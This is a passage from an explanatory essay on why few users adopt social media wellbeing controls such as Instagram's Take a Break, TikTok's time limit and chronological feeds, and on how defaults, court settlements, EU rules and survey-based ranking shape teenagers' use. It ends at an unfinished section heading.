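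There is some evidence that people don't know about the controls. The *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* quotes an internal document in which someone at Meta wrote that most users "don't know about the tools" and were unlikely to go into the settings to find them. Research that Meta employees cited in July 2019 also found that the tools were hard to locate. The plaintiffs' lawyers picked these lines from a huge number of documents to support their case, and the quotations give no percentage. But Volichenko also testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app.

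Ortutay reports that he also testified that people are far more likely to use a feature that is on by default than one they have to turn on. This could be because people don't know about the features, but the other explanations fit about as well. Someone who knows about a reminder but can't be bothered to set it will leave the setting alone, and so will someone who has no strong feelings about it.

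The limits experiment has the same ambiguity. Far more participants set a limit than had shown much interest in one at the start, but the surveys had made them aware of the tool and, at the same time, made it easier to use by guiding them through it. Some may also have set a limit out of politeness.

Mozilla's trial gives better evidence about how effort affects use. People with a one-click button gave feedback about twice as often as people who had to use YouTube's own menus. Both groups had volunteered for a study of unwanted recommendations, so they were probably about equally interested in getting rid of them. The button was also a constant reminder, so it's hard to attribute the whole difference to effort, but effort probably explains a good part of it.

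Effort should matter less for a control that people set once, such as Take a Break, a reminder that a teenager could turn on and leave on. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer who testified for the states, compared Take a Break to an airbag that drivers must switch on every time they get into the car. That comparison is a little unfair to Take a Break and better suits "not interested" buttons, which users may need to press dozens of times.

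People have some reason to doubt that the tools work. Many people in Mozilla's survey had tried to control their YouTube recommendations and seen no change. According to the school districts' lawyers, an earlier Meta tool that showed people how long they had spent on its apps miscounted the time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites an internal document suggesting that tools like Quiet Mode and Take a Break served as "proof points" but did little to change behavior. The judge was deciding only whether the states had enough evidence for a trial, not whether the tools had failed.

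Doubt about whether a control works is better at explaining why people stop using it than why they never try it. If more than 90% of teenagers who set the Take a Break reminder kept it, few lost enough faith in it to turn it off, and those who had never heard of it had no opinion about whether it worked. Doubt therefore probably explains little of the low adoption of Take a Break and more of the low use of feedback buttons, which people can press several times and still see the same sort of video.

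Some people don't want the control. In the limits experiment, about a third of participants had no interest in limiting their apps at the start. The researchers estimated that for about a quarter, temptation added only a few minutes a day. Volichenko agreed under cross-examination that Take a Break wouldn't suit every teenager. Someone who opens Instagram forty times a day for two minutes at a time might badly want to use it less, but would never scroll long enough to trigger the reminder.

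Many people without the reminder were probably dissatisfied, though. In a survey reported in a 2023 internal Instagram presentation, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 56% of teenagers found it difficult to manage their time on social media. If the survey was representative, more than half of all teenagers had this difficulty and did not use Take a Break, even if everyone who used it was among the 56%.

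The evidence on notifications is similar. According to a figure cited by the school districts' lawyers, 21% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly told Meta that notifications made it harder to manage their time there. That is more than twice the highest reported adoption rate for Quiet Mode. Before Quiet Mode launched, Meta's researchers had written that teenagers "would unanimously use" a feature that limited notifications to certain times of day. But agreeing with a researcher that a feature sounds useful is much easier than searching a settings menu for it later, so the researchers' remark is better evidence of what teenagers said they wanted than of how many would turn the feature on.

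Still, Quiet Mode's 8.7% adoption is almost five times Take a Break's 1.8%. If the only problem were that teenagers never opened their settings, adoption of both should have been about equally low. Perhaps more of them wanted quiet than wanted interruptions, or Instagram promoted Quiet Mode more. The figures may also come from different years, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An experiment could separate the explanations better. Instagram could tell some teenagers nothing, tell others about an optional reminder, give a third group the same message with a button that turns the reminder on, and give a fourth group the message, the button and evidence of how much time the reminder had saved people like them. If the message alone raised adoption, lack of knowledge was part of the problem. A further rise with the button would point to effort, and a further rise with the evidence would point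 to doubt that the reminder works. Most of those who still declined would probably not want the reminder, at least when Instagram asked. A naive user might decline and later regret it, so the researchers should ask again after a few weeks. No platform seems to have published a test like this.

Usage records don't show why 98% of teenagers did not use the reminder, so Meta could argue that they were content and its critics could argue that they were helpless. Instagram's records show the same setting for a teenager who has never heard of the reminder, one who keeps meaning to turn it on, one who gave up after dismissing it every night for two weeks, and one who likes their evenings as they are.

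Other people deal with the problem without using the platform's controls. The school districts' lawyers quote internal research on Facebook users who deleted the app or deactivated their accounts to curb their use. In the 2023 Instagram presentation, teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. If Ruth starts charging her phone in the kitchen and is asleep by midnight, she will still count as someone who uses none of Instagram's controls.

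## Do defaults decide the outcome?

A default, the setting that applies to users who do nothing, has a large effect on what people see and a much smaller one on when they stop. When researchers changed Facebook users' default feed, those users spent about a fifth less time on the site. When TikTok began showing teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes by default, their average use fell by a little over 1%. Once set, a feed requires no further decision from users, while a prompt requires them to decide again just when they most want to continue.

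### Why people stay with the default

Part of the reason is effort, and present bias allows a small effort to keep people where they are for a long time. Suppose that finding the right menu and switching to a calmer feed would take Ruth 3 units of effort, and that each of the next thirty days would then be 1 unit better. With her $\beta$ of 0.5, switching today is worth

$$-3 + 0.5 \times 30 = 12,$$

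but switching tomorrow is worth

$$0.5 \times (-3 + 29) = 13.$$

If Ruth waits a day, she loses a day of the better feed, but the effort of switching counts for only half as much because it is no longer in the present. Waiting comes out ahead by 1, so she puts off the switch, and the same thing happens every day after that. If she is naive, she always believes that she will switch tomorrow, and at the end of the month she still has the old feed. If she were sophisticated, she would notice that she is choosing between switching today and never switching.

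A default can also look like advice. If an app comes with a 60-minute limit, a teenager may conclude that an hour a day is about right. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, also makes people more likely to keep a default. Once they think of a setting as theirs, they focus more on what they would lose by changing it than on what they would gain.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would choose an option with no default, an effect of that size would raise the share to about three quarters, assuming people's leanings follow a bell curve. The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults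 worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A teenager who suspects an app switched on a reminder to please regulators may not take it as advice.

A company can also set no default and require an answer. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied an American firm that required new employees to say, within their first month, whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. The firm later dropped this requirement, and employees who wanted to join had to sign up on their own initiative. Three months after starting work, 69% of those who had to answer were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to sign up on their own. The second group took about two and a half years to reach the same enrollment rate.

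In Ruth's sum, a required answer removes the option of putting off the decision until tomorrow, and yes and no take the same effort. The firm had not preselected either answer, so the extra 28 percentage points can't come from people accepting a default. This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, though, not a randomized trial. Retirement saving is also something most people think they ought to do. A required question about break reminders might produce a smaller difference, but it would at least separate the teenagers who don't want reminders from those who never got around to turning them on.

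### Why Instagram left its reminder off

George Volichenko testified that hardly any teenagers used Instagram's Take a Break while it was optional, and that someone at the company proposed turning it on by default. The Next Web reports that Instagram rejected the idea because it expected the change to hurt its core metrics. According to Volichenko, many people feared that a safety feature users had to opt out of would cause large declines, which several levels of managers would then have to explain to their superiors.

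His account is one former employee's recollection, and it reports a fear rather than a measured effect. But managers don't usually worry that a feature will reduce viewing time if they expect people to ignore it. Meta's staff had predicted that the optional reminder wouldn't change total time, so they apparently thought the default would matter a good deal.

Money seems to have influenced a similar decision by Meta about whether to hide like counts. Platformer describes evidence from the states that Meta expected hiding them to reduce its advertising revenue by 1%, and then declined to hide them by default. Meta has long maintained that its research on whether hiding likes helped teenagers was inconclusive.

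In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically apply restrictions to users under 18. Take a Break is now on by default for them, along with a tool aimed at late-night use. Only Meta knows how much less time teenagers spent on Instagram afterwards, and it does not seem to have published the figure, which would show whether the managers' fears were justified.

Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer, called the original reminder "designed to fail" because most people never change such a setting, and those who do can snooze the message. Turning the reminder on by default solves the first problem, but people can still snooze it.

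### What the 97 percent measures

Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 in the United States keep the restrictions. By Volichenko's count, only about two in every 1,000 teenagers used the optional reminder, so this looks like a very large default effect.

Much of the 97% may reflect parents' authority rather than the default. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of the settings, so the figure includes any who asked and were refused, and any who never asked because they expected a refusal. Parents have to act too, so some of the same inertia affects them. Nobody can tell from the total how much is due to the default and how much to parental authority.

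Meta's 97% figure doesn't include sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, who would make a better test. They start with restrictions too, but *Meta's AI Will Now Guess Your Age On Instagram* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they have more freedom to change certain settings without asking a parent. If nearly all of them kept the settings they could change alone, that would be good evidence that the default itself, rather than the need for a parent's permission, kept those settings in place.

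The figure covers a bundle of settings, including who can contact a teenager and what content she sees. It doesn't measure whether she closes the app when the reminder appears. It may also miss teenagers who gave a false date of birth and never had a Teen Account. There are evidently many of them, since CNA's *Meta expands AI age checks for Instagram teens as lawsuits mount* reports Meta's November 2026 announcement that it would use AI age estimates to move millions more teenagers into the restrictions, even those whose stated birth dates make them adults.

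### Sixty minutes on TikTok

TikTok's default is a purer test, because it limited only time and teenagers could override it. In March 2023 the company announced a 60-minute daily limit for every user under 18. Users aged 13 to 17 who reached it could keep watching by entering a passcode themselves.

The results became public because Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against TikTok with faulty redactions, and a local radio station recovered the hidden text by copying and pasting it. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports from that text that teenagers in TikTok's tests averaged about 108.5 minutes a day before the tool and 107 minutes with it, a drop of 1.4%.

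Teenagers rarely stopped at the limit. If all of them had, nobody would have watched for more than 60 minutes, and the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, to 60 or less. The actual fall was about 3% of that.

The most likely explanation is that entering the passcode takes only a few seconds, so the effort $h$ is tiny compared with the temptation of another video. In the earlier table, a limit with too small an $h$ left Ruth scrolling as much as before and slightly more annoyed. The default brought the limit to teenagers who would never have looked for it, but did not help them stop.

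TikTok doesn't seem to have aimed for a large reduction in screen time. Allyn and colleagues report that the company judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and that one project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to another internal document, minors lack the executive function to control their screen time. If the company believed this, a limit that relied on minors' self-control was an odd choice. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context, and he listed the default limits among the company's safeguards. He could be right about the quotations, but the small change in minutes of use is harder to dismiss.

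The limits in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues cut use by 16%, more than ten times the percentage reduction from the default limit. Those participants had chosen their limits, so the results aren't directly comparable, but their limits were also much harder to bypass. To reduce use substantially, a default limit probably needs a delay before people can override it, a rule that changes take effect the next day, or a requirement to get another person's permission. The limit also has to be lower than the time people already spend, and if it covers only one app, people will spend many of the saved minutes on another.

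### What happened when Facebook's default feed changed

A feed default doesn't have this weakness, because the user has nothing to dismiss. The best evidence comes from an experiment that academics and Meta researchers ran during the 2020 American election, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

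The volunteers were heavy users. On Facebook, people with the usual ranking spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which works out to about 21% less time with the chronological feed (1.37 divided by 1.73). On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, or about 11% less time.

Facebook already had a chronological feed in 2020, called "Most Recent", so its users could have switched before the experiment, but most did not. Instagram offered no such choice at the time. Facebook's users spent less time there when the researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. They may have been stuck with a ranking that kept them longer than they wished. They may equally have tried both feeds, preferred the ranked one, and found the replacement duller. If Ruth closes a chronological feed after twenty minutes, she may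 have seen what her friends posted or she may be bored, and the logs would show the same reduction in either case.

With the new feed, people saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to hold back unreliable news, so the experiment may overstate how well Facebook's usual ranking filters out such news. Political attitudes hardly changed. Someone like Ruth would have seen fewer insults but more of some other things she didn't want.

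To find out what people preferred, the researchers could have ended the study by requiring every participant to choose one of the two feeds for the following month, with neither preselected. After three months with a feed, each participant would have known it well. Anyone comfortable with the old ranking would have gone back to it. If many people had stayed with the chronological feed, inertia would be a good explanation for why they hadn't chosen it before.

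A later experiment on X suggests that leaving a default may not fully undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more active and shifted toward more conservative positions on some issues. Moving the other way produced no comparable change. The researchers attribute this difference to the ranked feed leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed.

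People who change their feed setting late keep the accounts they followed under the old one. If two years of ranked recommendations have led Ruth to follow thirty accounts that rely on quarrels for attention, her "Following" tab will show all of their posts, newest first. She would need to unfollow those accounts as well as change the setting.

### The European rules, and a choice that wouldn't stay made

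European law gives users options but lets platforms choose the default. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several ways of ranking posts, users must be able to choose one at any time, directly from the place where the ranked posts appear. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Both articles apply today. A company can meet Article 38 and still start every user on the profiled feed. If defaults work on feeds as they do elsewhere, most people will stay on it.

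Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users who had switched to a non-profiled feed to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. On October 2, 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to keep users' choice of feed until they change it. The order covered users in the Netherlands and carried a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. It was a preliminary ruling in urgent proceedings, shortly before a national election, and Meta said it would appeal.

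The complaint matters because a setting that keeps resetting takes more effort to use. If Ruth's setting lasts, she switches once and benefits for months. If it resets every time she closes the app and she opens Instagram twenty times a day, she has to switch twenty times a day, including at midnight. People's failure to use the alternative would then be poor evidence that they preferred the default.

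The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has gone further by questioning whether optional tools are enough. On February 6, 2026, it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains the Commission's view that features such as infinite scroll can put people on "autopilot". In its press release, the Commission said TikTok's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and add little friction, and that parents need time and skill to set up its parental controls. The minute-and-a-half difference in TikTok's own test supports the first criticism. TikTok called the findings entirely meritless.

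In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. Eunews (2026) reports that both companies could still offer commitments to settle their cases, but in early September a spokesman said neither had made a satisfactory offer.

On November 6 the European Commission issued a finding against TikTok about the ranking of its For You feed. According to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission doubted that pressing "not interested" was enough to change what people see. It suggested that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make its controls easier to use, and stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. Ending the use of viewing time would change the feed even for people who never touch a setting.

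TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that its users have direct and intuitive control, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The findings on addictive design and the For You feed are all preliminary. A company can read the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

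### Time limits in the Meta settlement

The largest change to defaults so far comes from the American lawsuit in which Volichenko and Bejar testified. On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to about $18 billion. Outlook India's *Meta’s $18 Billion Settlement Explained* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement, and PPC Land's *meta blocks teens from facebook and instagram after two hours a day* reports that it took effect the day after she entered it.

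Meta (2026) lists the terms for users under 18. They treat time and ranking quite differently:

| Setting | If nobody acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | The limit applies | A teenager with a parent's permission |
| Ranking | The feed is personalized | The teenager, unless a parent requires the other feed |
| Autoplay | Videos play automatically | The teenager, unless a parent turns autoplay off |

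The apps will also block most of their features from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, mute most notifications during school hours, and show a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block, so a teenager can still talk to friends.

The two-hour limit is close to a hard limit for teenagers, because they can't get past it by typing a passcode. But it is an ordinary default for their parents, who can give in to repeated requests. The 15-minute prompts look more like TikTok's, and the limited evidence suggests they will save little time.

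The default matters most for ranking, but there the states settled for an option, which leaves the personalized feed on unless a user chooses otherwise. The 2020 experiment found that changing the default feed substantially reduced time spent, even without a time limit. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), Béjar made the related complaint that two hours of harmful recommendations are still harmful, and that a teenager may put the phone down still craving more.

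The agreement includes something close to a required choice. Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026) reports that Meta must offer the non-personalized feed to each new teenage account within ten days of detecting it, and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta may not preselect an answer. This is much better than leaving the setting in a menu, though it would help less if teenagers can put off the choice by closing the offer without answering. Their answers could also provide the first good figures on how many young people want such a feed when a platform asks them directly.

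According to Infobae, Instagram was introducing the chronological option and the 15-minute prompts by early December 2026. The two-hour limit and the night block will follow in 2027, with a general deadline of about February 27, so there is no evidence yet of the two-hour limit's effects.

Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* summarizes a research letter in the medical journal JAMA by Dimitri Christakis, Lauren Hale and others, based on the phone activity of 1,803 young Android users. A two-hour limit on Meta's apps would have affected only 7.7% of them, compared with 63.1% if the limit had also covered Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Meta's apps accounted for only about a fifth of these teenagers' time on the five platforms.

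The night block would reach far more people, 77.8% of those who used Meta's apps. That percentage may include anyone who opened one after midnight even occasionally, so it doesn't mean that three quarters were awake every night. The data go back as far as 2020, when the participants' habits may have been different, and Christakis and Hale have both been expert witnesses in lawsuits over social media. But Meta also makes their main point, that teenagers who run out of time on one app will move to another.

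The settlement tries to deal with this by making about $5.3 billion of the payment depend on YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and making payments of their own. If they join, Meta's limit becomes one hour per app, the night block lengthens to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last for ten years instead of five. The new limit would halve the time allowed for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but wouldn't affect one who splits her two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook. Infobae reports that YouTube and TikTok have so far refused to commit.

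Adults can't choose the same arrangement. The Korea Times reports that Meta will let people over 18 adopt versions of some controls, such as daily time reminders, but not the full set of teenage settings. Ruth can ask Instagram to remind her at half past eleven, but she can't choose the stronger limit, which someone else has to lift. Only teenagers get that limit, whether or not they want it.

### Limits imposed by judges and legislatures

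Other American limits came without Meta's agreement. Stocktonia reports that a judge in New Mexico ordered the company to limit minors to 90 hours a month, an average of three hours a day. A monthly limit leaves room for a rare night of heavy use that Ruth would have approved of in advance, such as the night the baby arrives, as long as she uses less on other days. It also lets a present-biased teenager use most of the hours in the first two weeks.

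A Virginia law sets a default limit of one hour a day on each social media app for under-16s. As in the Meta settlement, only a parent can change the default. The law was due to take effect in January 2026. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued on free-speech grounds, and in February a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement. Virginia imposed its default by law, which companies can challenge, whereas Meta agreed to the settlement.

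Athrappully reports that California's Assembly Bill 1709 bans features that could lead to compulsive use, including autoplay and personal recommendations, for children under 16. Such a law goes beyond setting a default, because a fifteen-year-old could not switch recommendations back on. Meta, Google and TikTok each sued on November 4, 2026, to stop the bill.

According to AFP, TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama in September 2026 by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers. Whether those limits cut use by more than a minute and a half will depend largely on how hard they are for teenagers to get past.

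## How does asking users compare with inferring what they want?

A platform can predict what people want even if they never open a settings menu, but it can be wrong about someone without that person finding out. Controls make mistakes easier to see, though they only help people who use them. In one short experiment, people who got articles chosen to match their predicted ideals felt better off than people who got the articles most likely to tempt them, though they enjoyed the reading less. Researchers have mostly tested the two approaches separately, and some newer systems combine them.

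### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Facebook uses survey answers to help rank Reels, its short videos. It asks randomly selected viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A model trained on these answers predicts the missing ones. According to Meta (2026), the answers are extremely sparse, and the model also uses the ranking system's existing predictions of users' behavior. A platform can then add the predicted answer to a post's score.

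This can reverse the order of two posts. In the earlier example from X, the strangers' quarrel scored about 0.25 and the garden photograph 0.12. Suppose that a survey-trained model gives Ruth an 80% chance of saying that the photograph was worth her time and a 20% chance of saying so about the quarrel. Suppose also that this prediction has a weight of 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The photograph now scores

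$$0.12 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.52,$$

and the quarrel scores

$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.35.$$

Ruth sees the photograph first, though nobody has asked her anything. If the weight on her predicted opinion were below about 0.22, the quarrel would still come first. The company sets that weight, so it decides how much her predicted opinion counts against her predicted behavior.

The company running the app also decides what to ask. Ruth might truthfully rate a video of a quarrel five out of five for matching her interests and still wish she hadn't watched it. Asking "Was this worth your time?" gets closer to what she wants on reflection, though her answer will still depend on when the app asks.

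Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the new model surfaces more niche, high-quality videos and has increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. If so, Meta gave up nothing by listening to its users. The harder test would be a survey question whose answers implied that Facebook should show people less of what keeps them watching.

### Why behavior alone can't show who is satisfied

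Studying behavior more closely instead of surveying users can fail to show a platform what they want, even if the company cares only about their happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl.

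Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. A session begins with videos that the forward-looking self wants. After each one, there is a chance $q$ that she still has something to gain from continuing, so this part lasts $1/(1-q)$ videos on average. Each video is worth $\bar v$ to her, and watching it means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing, such as sleeping.

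Eventually she has had enough, but she can't leave until a video fails to grab her. With probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", a video carries her straight to the next one before she has thought about it. This adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ videos, which give her nothing and still cost her $W$ each. Her average session length $T$ and net gain $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

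If $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that Ruth and her neighbor Tom both have a $\bar v$ of 4 and a $W$ of 1, but Tom's interest lasts longer and Ruth finds it harder to stop:

| | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of still having something to gain, $q$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness, $p$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Videos wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Videos watched after having had enough | 1 | 4 |
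| Average session | 6 | 6 |
| Net gain | 14 | 2 |

The platform sees Ruth and Tom watch six videos each. More data on session length won't help tell them apart, because swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser extension that reranks posts based on a person's activity, would have the same problem.

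Suppose the platform tries videos that are slightly harder to look away from, which raises Ruth's $p$ to 0.85. Her average session grows to 7.7 videos, so the change looks like a success, but her net gain falls to 0.3. If $p$ rises above about 0.857, she stops visiting. The company sees engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quits. This assumes that Ruth correctly foresees how her evenings will go. If she were naive, she might keep opening the app after it had stopped being worth it, and the company wouldn't get even this late sign of a problem.

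Longer sessions can be a good sign. If the platform finds better videos, $q$ and $\bar v$ can rise together, and Ruth stays longer because she gets more out of watching. A funny video can be both harder to leave and more enjoyable. In the model, engagement is a reasonable guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, but the platform can't tell from session lengths whether those conditions hold.

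Asking people how they feel after a session can distinguish Ruth from Tom. With the numbers above, a three-video session leaves Tom better off by about 6 on average and Ruth by about 4. A twenty-video session leaves Tom better off by about 53 and Ruth worse off by about 9. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, as Ruth's does, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of survey answers to find out when engagement can be trusted as a sign of what users want. A platform could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they actually spend. But it shouldn't simply minimize the difference, since someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

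The model counts only the forward-looking self's gains and losses. This assumption about whose preferences matter is reasonable for Ruth, who stands by her Sunday plan all week, but the equations don't prove it.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could infer people's ideal preferences. The researchers showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked them how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles, using only how inclined each person was to read the other 42 now or save them for later.

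In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the same 42 posts. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them an article chosen by the model of actual preferences, by the model of ideal preferences, or at random. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences was more likely to pick a salacious paternity scandal.

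Participants could accept their recommended article or take a random one from the ten. Of those recommended the actual-preference article, 52% accepted, compared with 40% of those recommended the ideal-preference article. Everyone then read the recommended article, regardless of their choice. On seven-point scales, people who got the ideal-preference article enjoyed it less (3.52 against 4.02) but felt it made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and felt their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

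This is good evidence that software can learn to predict ideals well enough to matter. The models were not given the new participants' ideal ratings, so they relied entirely on what they had learned from other people. But the experiment covered one article in one sitting, and it made people read something many of them would otherwise have skipped. On a real platform, Ruth could scroll past the finance tips to the scandal, and then the tips wouldn't help her.

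As the researchers define it, an ideal preference is also one that a person wishes she had. Ruth might wish she were someone who reads about pensions on a Friday night, but still choose to read about the scandal after thinking it over calmly. Reading about the scandal would then be her reflective preference.

### Ranking by people's own answers

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users about every post instead of predicting what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

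Users rated tweets from the ranked feed very slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower, by 0.18. The ranked feed also contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. If Ruth says she wants fewer quarrels, she may partly mean that she wants to see people like her insulted less often.

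When people rated several tweets equally, the researchers put the less hostile ones first instead of breaking the tie at random. This greatly reduced hostility toward opponents without showing people more from their own side. The designers were also adding a value of their own, though only where users had expressed no preference.

Nobody scrolled through the third feed, which was simulated from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected by Twitter's own ranking. Milli and colleagues note that people might welcome polite posts from their political opponents if there were more of them to choose from. They also cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favor their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse.

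### Arranging a feed for someone else

The study by Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing a feed control, because people did the ranking themselves. In a preliminary survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but hadn't engaged with those sources more than with unreliable ones.

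Twenty people aged 18 to 24 went on to the interviews. Each chose one of three invented users (an activist, an independent or a young conservative) and arranged 15 Facebook posts into a feed for that person. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random feeds did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying.

These feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement-ranked one. This seems to conflict with the simulation on Twitter, but the researchers had deliberately balanced the 15 posts, and participants were choosing for an invented user while an interviewer watched. Choosing for someone else may have encouraged them to be high-minded. One participant left out a dark story because "I don't think they need to deal with something like this." That participant was doing roughly what a platform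 does when it infers a user's best interests.

Four of the 20 produced something like an engagement-ranked feed. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources to trust. Kim and colleagues also excluded four people from the study because their behavior already matched what they said they wanted, so we can't tell from the interviews how common the mismatch is. The engagement-ranked feed was the same for everyone, which made it a weaker comparison than a personalized one would have been.

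| Study | Whose judgment chose the posts | What the researchers measured | Did users operate a control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | A model trained on other people's answers | Choices, enjoyment, feeling better off | No |
| Milli and colleagues | The user's own answer about each tweet | The content of a simulated feed | No |
| Kim and colleagues | A participant choosing for an invented user | Quality, variety and satisfaction | Yes, but for someone else |

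None of the three studies compared feeds that people controlled themselves with feeds based on inferred preferences. Khambatta and colleagues still recommend controls, so that someone could ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, regardless of what she clicks on.

### Mistakes that users notice and mistakes they don't

Suppose 1,000 people have viewing records just like Ruth's. If asked, 700 would say that quarrels waste their time and 300 would say that they enjoy them. A model that uses only these records makes the same prediction for everyone, a 30% chance of finding the next quarrel worthwhile. If the platform then shows them all fewer quarrels, it helps 700 people but deprives the other 300 of quarrels they enjoy, and those 300 may never know why their feeds became duller.

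Now suppose the platform offers a "fewer quarrels" setting instead, and 2% of the 700 find it and use it. This helps 14 people and takes nothing from the 300. If everyone's gain or loss is about the same size, inference does much more good overall. But if 300 people disliked quarrels and 700 enjoyed them, the platform might show everyone more quarrels, and Ruth would be worse off because of what other people said.

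Survey answers may also come from an unrepresentative group, even if the platform chooses at random whom to ask, because some people won't answer. If people who are absorbed in a quarrel swipe the question away, the model will learn mostly from people who weren't.

People sometimes notice a bad inference from its results. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study liked a single conspiracy theory post and was then flooded with similar ones. Missing posts are harder to notice, as is also true in Bonsai. If an old friend's posts disappear, Ruth may assume that the friend has stopped posting.

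The wishes people state can be self-flattering or out of date, and many people never state any. Sometimes a person has a wish but can't put it into words. Most of the systems that combine asking with inferring try to solve this last problem.

### Reactions that become rules

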